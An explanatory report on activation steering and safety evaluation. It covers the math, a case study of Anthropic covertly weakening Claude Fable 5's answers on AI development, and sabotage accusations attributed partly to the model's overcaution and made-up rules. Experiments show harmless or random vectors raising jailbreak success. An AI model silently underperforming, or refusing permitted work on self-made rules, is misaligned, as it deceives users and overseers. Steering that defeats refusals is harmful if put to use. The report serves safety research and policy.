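# Should Steering an AI Model at Inference Time Require a New Safety Evaluation?

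## How steering changes a model without retraining it

Activation steering changes how an AI model behaves while it is running by adding a list of numbers to its internal calculations. This can make the model's answers more formal, for example, or more truthful, or less helpful on some subject. The model is not retrained, and the file that holds it stays the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to image generators of the mid-2010s, but the version for language models took shape in 2023. Steering raises a problem for regulators because developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and a rule about such tests has to specify which later changes require new ones.

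### Weights, activations and the steering formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

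Two sorts of number take part in this. The weights are the numbers that training fixes and the model file stores, and they are the same for every user and every text. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a given text, so they differ from one request to the next and are never part of the file. In one version of Llama 2, an openly downloadable model from Meta, each token has 4,096 activations at each layer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, count five points at which someone could intervene in the process: the weights, the prompt, the lists that first represent the tokens, the activations, and the picking of the next token. Steering works on the activations, by the formula

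new activation = old activation + strength × vector

or, in symbols, h′ = h + αv. Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (a list of the same length), and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing happens, and a negative α pushes the model the opposite way.

The same steering vector can change a model in rather different ways depending on how strongly it is applied. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered a model towards truthful answers and found that its score for answers both true and informative rose with strength and then fell. At high strengths the model increasingly replied that it had no comment, which is never false but is uninformative. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in two other models. The tendency towards the wanted trait grew steadily at small strengths and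 then levelled off, while the text was most coherent near zero strength and became less so as steering increased in either direction.

### How to make a steering vector

Steering vectors are usually computed by comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts. *Activation Addition*, the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for an opposite prompt, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the differences over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise from any single pair.

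Suppose a developer wants replies in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built such a vector by pairing each query with the same query plus an instruction to use JSON. They recorded the activations at the last token of both versions and averaged the differences. With three activations per token in place of thousands, and two pairs in place of hundreds, the sum looks like this:

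| | With the JSON instruction | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 1) | (3, −2, 1) |
| Average | | | (2, −1, 2) |

The steering vector is (2, −1, 2). A user then sends a new request that doesn't mention JSON, and at the chosen layer one token has the activations (4, 3, 0). At strength 0.5, the developer adds half of that vector, (1, −0.5, 1), and the model's later layers work from the result, (5, 2.5, 1).

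Researchers can also find directions inside a model without writing prompt pairs. In May 2024, Anthropic ran a 24-hour public demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude*. The company had found a pattern of activity that appears when its model Claude processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and it strengthened that pattern. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

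### The same change as a changed file

A layer typically ends with a step that multiplies an intermediate list z by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, known as the bias. Training sets the bias and the file stores it, so it counts among the weights. The layer then adds all this to r, the list carried forward from earlier steps:

h = r + Wz + b

Adding a steering vector at this point gives

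h′ = r + Wz + b + αv = r + Wz + (b + αv)

The values in the last bracket are constants that don't depend on the text, so anyone who can edit the file can replace b with them. The edited model then computes the same activations as the steered one and gives the same answers, apart from rounding, without running any steering software. If a model has no bias at that point, the editor can treat b as a row of zeros and add a bias there.

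In the JSON example, suppose r + Wz is (3, 1, −1) and b is (1, 2, 1), which add up to the (4, 3, 0) above. Changing b to (2, 1.5, 2) makes the layer produce (5, 2.5, 1), exactly as steering did. The new b also matches steering at every other token, because steering would have added the same amount there.

People have released steering both as part of a model's weights and as a separate file applied while the model runs. The method of Li and colleagues shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. However many heads are selected, the shifts add up to one constant vector per layer, and Li and colleagues give the formula for writing that vector into the bias. *honest_llama_7B*, available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, is a complete model of 6.74 billion numbers with the intervention already included. At two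 bytes per number, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, also on Hugging Face, is a 0.14-megabyte file that a program loads alongside Meta's unmodified Llama 2, which then takes about 1.8 times as long to run. The two downloads start from different versions of Llama, so their answers differ somewhat, but the method allows someone to release one base model in both forms. A rule that applied only to changed weights would then cover the large file and miss the small one, even though users got the same answers from each.

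Steering is equivalent to adding a bias only if the vector and its strength are the same at every token. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this fixed form as the most common one, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that *Activation Addition* adds its vector at a single token position. The steering toolkit documented in IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* lets the user steer all tokens, only those after the prompt, only the last few, or those from a given position onwards. Of these settings, only "all tokens" is exactly equivalent to a bias, because a bias acts on the user's prompt as well as on the reply.

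### Why conditional steering does not fit into a bias

Conditional steering is steering that someone switches on only for certain requests. Lee and colleagues do it with a second vector, the condition vector, made from prompts of the kind they want to catch, such as hate speech. As the model reads a request, the program measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector:

h′ = h + f(h) × αv

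where f(h) is 1 if the match passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. Their example model refuses a prompt that romanticises suicide and still names two countries that use the euro. With ordinary, unconditional steering towards refusal it turns down both.

A new bias b* could not reproduce this. For the question about the euro, b* would have to equal b, and for the harmful prompt it would have to equal b + αv. Both can hold only if αv is zero, which means no steering. The same problem applies to finer versions. In *GAPS* (2026), the switch depends on the current activations at each token and works separately on each number in the list, and the JSON method that Xiong and colleagues test recalculates the strength from each activation. A developer could still put the condition vector and the threshold into the model file, but the program that runs the model would then have to carry out the comparison.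 That would add a new component, whereas a bias edit only changes an existing value.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes some or all of the weights, has effects that vary with the text. If training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔWz, and z differs from token to token. Evidence suggests that a constant vector can still be a good substitute, at least in some settings. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image generators that others had improved by reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards good outputs. They froze the original models and added vectors that were identical for every prompt and every token. The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the improvement. For one of the base models, they contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in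 the fine-tuned add-on they imitated. This works because later layers combine the constant vector with the activations the prompt has already produced, so the same vector has different effects on different prompts.

A weight change can also be converted into a steering vector. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compute how a layer's activations respond to a small fraction of the weight change from fine-tuning, average that response over sample texts, and use the average as a steering vector. The vector only approximates the effect of the weight change, but a developer could train a behaviour into a model, extract the vector, and deploy it on the original weights.

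Steering and fine-tuning aren't interchangeable in general. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prove that each can represent functions the other cannot. Fine-tuning a layer's output matrix changes what the layer adds to the activations it receives, but not those activations themselves, whereas steering after the layer acts on the sum of both. Their steering method came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters, though its shift can depend on the input, which makes it more flexible than a constant vector.

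### Steering beside other ways of changing a model

Steering is one of several ways to adjust a finished model. People can also put instructions ahead of the user's text in a system prompt, change sampling settings such as how much randomness is allowed in picking the next token, or quantise the model, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory.

| Change | What it alters | Who can make it | What trace it leaves |
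|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text the model reads | Developer, hosting company, most customers | Readable text in the request; same weights |
| Sampling settings | The choice of the next token | Developer, hosting company, often customers | A few settings; same weights |
| Quantisation | Most weights, each by a little | Anyone who holds the weights | Usually a new, smaller file |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Anyone who holds the weights; customers of a training service | A new model file or an add-on file |
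| Steering while the model runs | Activations | Anyone who controls the running program; customers if the host allows it | A short vector and some settings; same weights |
| Constant steering stored as a bias | The bias in one or a few layers | Anyone who holds the weights | A new file that differs in a few thousand numbers per layer |

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering belongs in this list as a form of model adaptation, and that researchers have wrongly treated it as mainly a tool for studying models. They rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse and steering as easy, since removing the vector restores the old behaviour at once. This helps a developer who finds a fault, but it makes an inspector's job harder, because a vector that was active on Monday may leave nothing to find on Tuesday unless somebody kept a record. A system prompt is just as easy to remove, but a person can read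 it and get some idea of what it does, which is not true of the thousands of decimals in a steering vector.

### Who can steer

Four parties can steer a model. The developer trains the model, has full access to its internals, and can steer the version it sells. Anthropic did so openly with the bridge demonstration. In June 2026 it disclosed a less visible use of steering in Claude Fable 5. Simon Willison drew wider attention to that use in a blog post, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

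A hosting company sells access to models it runs, often ones that others have trained and released. It controls the serving software, and can use ready-made modules to add steering. *EasySteer* (2025) adds such a module to vLLM, a program for running language models at scale, with little change to the model's own code. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a vLLM plug-in that takes the steering vector, layers and strength from a configuration file.

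The plug-in also accepts different values for a single request. A host that passed this option on would let its customers, the third party, steer a model whose weights they have never held. Customers can do only what the host offers, but the host may not know what a customer's vector is for.

Finally, anyone who has downloaded open weights can steer the model without permission and with little equipment beyond what running it takes. Li and colleagues could locate truthful directions with as few as 40 samples, and Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat. Small-scale fine-tuning also takes few resources now, so steering did not create the problem of altered open models, but it does reduce the resources needed to alter them.

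### What a safety evaluation covers

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it and usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, describes tests of the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, exploit software flaws, and automate AI research. Testers also sent the model harmful requests, checked how it handled conversations about suicide, tried to hijack it through malicious content in the material it was working on, and looked for reckless or deceptive conduct during long tasks.

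Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, the general release, adds classifiers, which are filters that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and block them or send them to an older model. Mythos 5 goes to selected partners without those restrictions. On tests of writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers sent the requests there. The same weights therefore produced very different results on tests of how dangerous the model is, and Anthropic notes throughout which version each test used. The company also found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of this by rewriting the system prompt on its own website, so customers who use the same weights without that prompt don't get the fix.

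Such tests therefore measure the deployed configuration, which includes everything that determines the outputs users get, such as the weights, any steering, the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings. Xiong and colleagues likewise treat a model together with its fixed steering vector as the target of an attack in their experiments. A test result records how one configuration responded to a sample of requests. Applying it to another configuration requires some reason to think that the difference does not affect the property under test. Such reasons are hard to find for steering, because the layers after the vector is added turn one change into many different effects, and experiments have found that vectors made for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals.

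Strictly applied, a requirement to re-evaluate a model after any change to the running system would mean new tests after every system prompt edit and every small adjustment of the sampling settings. No developer works that way, and a regulator who demanded it would probably get very poor tests. A rule therefore has to allow some changes without new tests. Requiring tests only when the weights change would be easy to enforce, because anyone with the file can check whether it has changed, but it would treat some equivalent changes differently. Constant steering can be built into the weights or applied while the model runs, with the same effect on users, and only the first would require new tests. Conditional steering, which can target one subject or one group of users, would not require them unless the rule also covered changes to the running system.

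A model has passed its safety tests in one deployed configuration, and someone then steers it without changing the stored weights. Should the rules on evaluation, release and liability treat this as a modification that requires re-evaluation? If so, which kinds of steering should require it, how much of the testing must be repeated, and which of the four parties has to do it?

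## Hidden steering in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote in the system card that it would weaken some of the model's answers without telling the people who asked. These answers concerned the development of advanced AI models. Steering vectors were one of three methods the company named for weakening them. After protests, Anthropic dropped the practice within two days. It also rewrote the card, which no longer contains the original passage, but several writers had copied it.

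### The safeguard and the reasons for it

Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines (software for the first and longest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

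Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a company can store separately and load only for chosen requests. With any of these methods, a detector first had to select the requests, so any steering was conditional.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the excerpt that Willison published. If "traffic" means requests, that is about one request in 3,300. The effect on a single customer could still have been large. If all the altered requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have altered 30 per cent of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times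 as much, the share would have been 3 per cent. Anthropic's revised card gives no count of the requests actually altered.

Fable 5's other new safeguards were visible. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When one of these classifiers passed a request to Claude Opus 4.8, the user received a notice. Anthropic did not mention the limits on AI development in the post. It said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards. Sessions with hidden steering also involved no fallback, so customers who relied on the post would have mistaken a weakened answer for the best the model could do.

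Anthropic gave two reasons in the card for restricting this kind of work. First, it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that danger was. Second, its terms of service banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would restrict even the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

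Anthropic explained the secrecy only afterwards, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until its notice stops appearing. A developer can counter this by broadening the classifier, but that takes time and catches more harmless requests. An invisible safeguard can be narrow, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

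That is an advantage, but Anthropic had already accepted the risk of probing in cybersecurity and biology, where someone who got past a classifier might get help with an attack or a weapon. The risk of probing alone therefore can't explain why the limits on AI development had to be secret, and the deciding factor seems to have been speed.

### Protest and reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

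Others objected mainly to the concealment. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to openly downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that users would worry about far more requests than Anthropic altered. He wrote that if users suspected 3 per cent of their queries, that would be much worse than openly switching models in 0.3 per cent of cases.

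Mowshowitz also pointed out, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. Much of this happens in training, and even the developers don't always know what they have suppressed. The June safeguard was different because Anthropic chose the requests one by one, so two customers could use what looked like the same product and only one would get its full ability.

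Anthropic apologised within two days. It told *WIRED* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps now show which model answered. API customers get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead. Anthropic warned that it would flag more harmless requests until it had improved the classifiers.

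The new safeguard kept the restriction but no longer hid it. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive. The company later restored access.

### Publishing a change and telling those affected

Goldman describes the original passage as buried in a 319-page document. In the revised card, the section on these safeguards begins on page 13, in the introduction, so a careful reader would have found it quickly. Several readers did, and their protests forced a change within two days. Outsiders would have struggled to detect such narrow steering from the model's answers alone, so without the card there might have been no protest.

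Publication was much less useful to the people who received weakened answers. Suppose a researcher asked Fable 5 to find the fault in a training run and got poor advice. She could learn from the card that Anthropic weakened some answers on this subject, but not whether it had weakened hers. She had no particular reason to repeat the work with another model, and she might have blamed her own method for the failure. A researcher whose request Anthropic had left alone was also worse off, because she could no longer assume that a poor answer was unintended.

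The lack of notice also hid the detector's errors. Under the replacement, users know when Anthropic has flagged a request, so they can report mistakes through feedback in the program they are using or an appeal form. With the hidden version, someone doing unrelated work could have received weakened answers indefinitely without anyone at Anthropic hearing about it. That would also have made it hard to confirm the low false positive rate that Anthropic gave as a reason for secrecy.

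Even a visible notice may not reach everyone affected. When a company builds a product on the API, Anthropic sends the reason for a refusal to that company's software. The person using the product learns the reason only if the company passes it on.

Regulators and outside testers need to know that the safeguard exists, what triggers it, how it works and what the developer found when testing it, but they don't need to know about individual requests. Emissions rules similarly require carmakers to describe certain engine software to the authorities. The June passage was too general for users, and it also gave regulators and testers too little detail. Anthropic named the subject and estimated the share of traffic, but it listed possible methods without saying which it used, and it said only what side effects it expected.

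### The accusations of November 2026

Five months later, developers again accused Anthropic of weakening their work. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic employee, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. The post drew 2.5 million views, according to *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026). Another developer said he had reproduced the behaviour and compared learning curves from one run with Claude and one with Google's Gemini, but a single pair of runs can't distinguish sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Users also circulated an excerpt about invisible limits on AI research. Faisal called it unverified, though it closely resembled the passage Anthropic had removed from the card in June.

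Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, attributed some of the reports to overcaution, in which the model follows its own made-up rules too strictly during long tasks. 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives this account and adds that Anthropic admitted to the hidden limits of Fable 5's first two days. The company also said that it openly limits Fable 5.2, a later model, to the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in skills that could speed up AI development. Arbus said that Anthropic does not now degrade answers about AI research at inference time, according to Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), a weak source because a Claude model wrote it.

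The limited evidence favours Anthropic. When Xinya Du corrected one of the experiments behind the accusations, the gap shrank to 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and Claude had written about a quarter more code. Some developers had questioned Claude and treated its admissions as evidence. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, objected that this proves nothing, since a model will almost always apologise when questioned, even for a good decision.

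Users could not check the denial, however, because a poor answer looks the same whether it comes from a hidden vector, a limit set in training or an unintended error. Anthropic had shown in June that hidden steering was possible in a commercial product, and its later assurances did not change that.

Faisal reports that Anthropic describes the limit in Fable 5.2 as a cap set during training, so tests on the finished model include the cap. Anthropic added the June safeguard at inference, and had tested that model largely without it.

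### What Anthropic tested

It is still unclear exactly what Anthropic added. The original passage listed the three methods using "such as" and "or", so Anthropic could have used any of them, a mixture, or something else. The revised card calls the old safeguard a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of these. The difference would matter under a rule that required new tests only when weights change, because parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the only one of the three methods that adds weights.

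Anthropic got most of the card's safety results from Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards. It ran the cybersecurity tests with safeguards off. For many of the biological and chemical tests, it used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its main assessment of conduct was a set of about 2,900 automated investigations in which other AI models tried to get Mythos 5 to deceive, act recklessly or cooperate with misuse. In the launch post, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two are "the same underlying model".

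This approach makes sense for dangerous capabilities. Steering meant to make a model worse at AI development is unlikely to make it better, so the unsteered model's result is a reasonable upper limit. The same reasoning does not apply to honesty. In its investigations, Anthropic scores a model on whether it omits facts that users would find important and whether it admits to poor work. A model that presents deliberately weaker answers as its best could do worse on both. The card contains no separate scores for the model with the hidden safeguard active.

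Anthropic did run a smaller set of about 440 investigations on Fable 5 with safeguards on, limited to attempts at misuse. Requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the transcripts. The company describes the safeguards in this test as its misuse classifiers "as they existed in early June", but does not say whether they included the limits on AI development.

The same doubt applies to Fable 5's capability scores. They reflect its "production safeguards", and the effect of the visible ones can sometimes be measured. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus, and it scored 84.3 per cent against 88.0 per cent for Mythos 5. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, includes designing new optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training), which is close to the work Anthropic wanted to restrict.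 Fable 5 came first, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the hidden safeguard switched on during the test.

The original card also had a footnote on how well aligned models that had the hidden safeguard were, meaning how closely they behaved as Anthropic intends. Anthropic deleted it on 11 June as no longer relevant, and the excerpts that Lambert, Willison and Mowshowitz published don't include it. The footnote was part of a discussion of whether Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic judged this unlikely, partly because it had found no consistent goals in the model that would lead to this. But a developer can weaken a rival's research by steering the model, whatever the model's goals, and tests of the unsteered model cannot measure that risk.

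Anthropic published one comparison of the model with and without the hidden safeguard. It appears in the card's section on model welfare, which covers the possibility that Claude has experiences that matter morally. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and the model showed signs of distress. The developers then tracked distress through the model's behaviour and through probes, which are detectors that read its activations. The released version showed no more distress than the unmodified model.

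These tests show that a safeguard aimed at one subject could disturb the model's reasoning on others, and that Anthropic could find and fix such a fault before release. The company also had experience testing steered models, since elsewhere in the card it steered Mythos 5 to reduce its awareness of being tested or graded and measured how its behaviour changed. On the hidden safeguard's effects on refusals, honesty and the security of the model's code, the surviving text contains only Anthropic's expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" outside the restricted work.

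## Experiments on what benign steering does to safety

Outsiders can't test whether Anthropic's hidden safeguard weakened the model's refusals, because they can't add or remove steering in a closed model. They have run many similar tests on open models, usually by adding a vector made for some harmless purpose and measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The rate goes up in most of these experiments, though some vectors lower it.

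### Vectors made from harmless data

Xiong and colleagues took the position of a developer who only wants a more useful product. They steered three open models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B (7B means seven billion weights). They used the JSON vector described earlier and a compliance vector meant to stop the models from refusing innocent requests. They built the compliance vector from 100 everyday instructions, such as adding punctuation to a sentence, each paired with one answer that complied and one that refused. They used no harmful text to build either vector.

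They then tried the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, both as written and after an automated attack had disguised them. The attacker could send text and read the replies, like any customer, but had no access to the steering.

| Model and vector | Intended gain | Form of the harmful requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, compliance | Refusals of harmless requests: 2% → 0% | As written | 2% → 38.5% |
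| Llama 3, compliance | The same | Disguised | 73% → 93% |
| Llama 2, compliance | Refusals of harmless requests: 9% → 6% | Disguised | 77% → 95% |
| Llama 2, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | As written | 0% → 11.5% |
| Llama 2, JSON | The same | Disguised | 77% → 88.75% |

The compliance vector did Llama 3 too little good to justify the damage to safety, since the model refused only two in a hundred harmless requests before steering. The JSON vector brought a larger benefit, and the damage it did is more surprising, because the format of an answer has no obvious connection with whether the model should give one. Some of the other evidence is weak. Two further attacks on Llama 2 used only 50 requests each, so a rise from 10 to 14 per cent with the JSON vector amounts to two extra answers. The paper's summary also reports success rates of up to 99 per cent, but that figure appears in none of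 its tables.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to how models refuse. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, whereas one that opens with "Sure" or JSON's opening curly bracket has already begun to answer. When they compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 3 and Gemma with and without steering, the largest differences were in the first few tokens. Steering also moved the activations for many harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 60 per cent of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with either vector, though such maps distort distances, so this is only an illustration.

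The measured drop in refusals depends on which automatic judge is used. On a second set of harmful requests, the compliance vector lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25 to 11 per cent according to one judge, a drop of 14 points, and from 86 to 30 per cent according to another, a drop of 56 points. A rule that set a maximum acceptable loss of refusals would therefore have to name the judge.

### Vectors with no purpose at all

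In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 random steering vectors on Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, using the 100 harmful requests in another test set, JailbreakBench. On average, Llama 3 answered 17 per cent of the requests and Qwen 10 per cent. The paper's headline figure is a rise in the share of requests answered from 0 to between 2 and 27 per cent. The 27 per cent is Llama 3's rate for requests about malware and hacking, its worst category. Its rate for requests that called for expert advice was 6 per cent.

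Korznikov and colleagues also used vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that each correspond to a recognisable subject. Of 1,000 such features in Llama 3.1 8B, 668 led the model to answer at least five of the 100 requests. The strongest, which led it to answer 49, was labelled "brand identity". A reviewer who used labels to decide which vectors needed safety tests would have left this one untested. A feature that got the model to answer one request it would otherwise refuse was often little more likely than average to do the same for another, so a test with only a handful of requests could easily miss a dangerous vector.

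This steering was strong, with random vectors 1.5 to 2 times as long as the model's average activation at that layer. Few developers would deliberately steer this strongly. But Korznikov and colleagues also got harmful answers by using the "brand identity" feature through a public steering service at its default settings.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies because each strength multiplies a vector whose length varies from study to study. In Korznikov's experiments, a strength of 1.5 means one and a half times the length of a typical activation. In work that uses raw averages of differences, as in the earlier JSON example, it means one and a half times that average, whatever its length. A legal limit on strength would also have to specify the vector's length.

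### Why standard checks miss the damage

A careful developer would test a steered model on harmful requests before release, but the most common version of that test can make an unsafe model look safe. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, which is refusing innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models of up to 8 billion weights. Every method included some way to preserve refusals of harmful requests, and they chose the steering strength that best separated harmful requests from innocent ones.

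Most of this worked by the usual standards. The models answered more innocent questions, and their scores for general knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly held up. They still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then added each of 25 known attack prompts to the start of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests per model. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge rated harmful, with the range across the five methods.

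| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Plain, steered | With attack prompts, unsteered | With attack prompts, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 2–13% | 45% | 64–75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 7–15% | 40% | 45–58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4–13% | 8% | 16–23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% | 4% | 40% | 50–56% |

Gemma is the clearest case. Anyone who tested it only with plain requests would have concluded that steering made it safer.

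Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in the model's activations and found that harmful requests disguised by an attack prompt produce activations close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless therefore also makes it more willing to answer the disguised ones. They also reviewed twelve earlier papers and benchmarks on steering. Ten had not tested whether the model kept closely related behaviour, such as refusing what it should refuse, and none had tested this under attack.

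Tests that show nothing wrong could thus satisfy a requirement to "repeat the safety tests" after steering. The requirement would need to include attacks, and the results should be compared with those for the same model unsteered, because these models were already easy to attack. Attacks on Gemma, for example, succeeded 56 per cent of the time with steering, but they had already succeeded 40 per cent of the time without it.

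### Could a vector's direction predict the harm?

Full tests take time, so a faster way to sort dangerous vectors from harmless ones would be useful. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that steered for truthfulness in 2023, suggest one in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They made nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and a short-sighted preference for rewards, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Without an attack template, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple templates, the changes ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50.

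The effects of steering were hard to predict from the names of the traits. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised the rate, as one might guess, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it.

The vectors' directions were a much better guide. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend heavily on a single direction in its activations, which one can estimate by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this refusal direction makes the model refuse more. Li and colleagues measured how far each steering vector v points the same way as the refusal direction r, using the cosine similarity:

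overlap = (v · r) / (length of v × length of r)

The product v · r multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The overlap is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. The JSON vector from the earlier example, (2, −1, 2), has length 3. If the refusal direction is (0, 0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, the product is 0 − 0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2, and the overlap is −2.2 ÷ 3, or about −0.73. Adding the JSON vector would then push the model strongly away from refusing. When vectors have thousands of numbers instead of three, most overlaps are far closer to zero.

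For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the attack success rate rose as they increased the strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and compared this rate with the overlap. Under one of the attacks, the overlap explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors (R² ≥ 0.85) in five of the models and almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. This contrast didn't hold in the other conditions. The smallest model's R² was 0.66 with plain requests and 0.88 with the other attack, while two larger models each dropped to between 0.61 and 0.64 in one of those conditions. The relation was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and condition, though each result rests on only nine vectors.

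This screening test would take very little data or compute. Li and colleagues needed 320 prompts to find a model's refusal direction, and checking a new vector against it takes a fraction of a second. A developer would have to calibrate the test for each model. On the fitted lines for the same attack, a vector with an overlap of −0.1 raised the success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector with no overlap in Qwen 2.5 32B, but by less than 4 points more in Llama 2 7B.

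A strongly negative overlap is thus a good reason to expect trouble. A small overlap is much weaker evidence of safety. Two vectors with thousands of random numbers are almost always close to right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.016 for a model with 4,096 activations per token. Korznikov's random vectors would nearly all have passed the screen, and at high strength they produced harmful answers anyway. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods makes its vector exactly perpendicular to a refusal direction computed in much the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B it still raised the share of harmful answers under attack by 25 points. (This method removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one, so the comparison is imperfect.)

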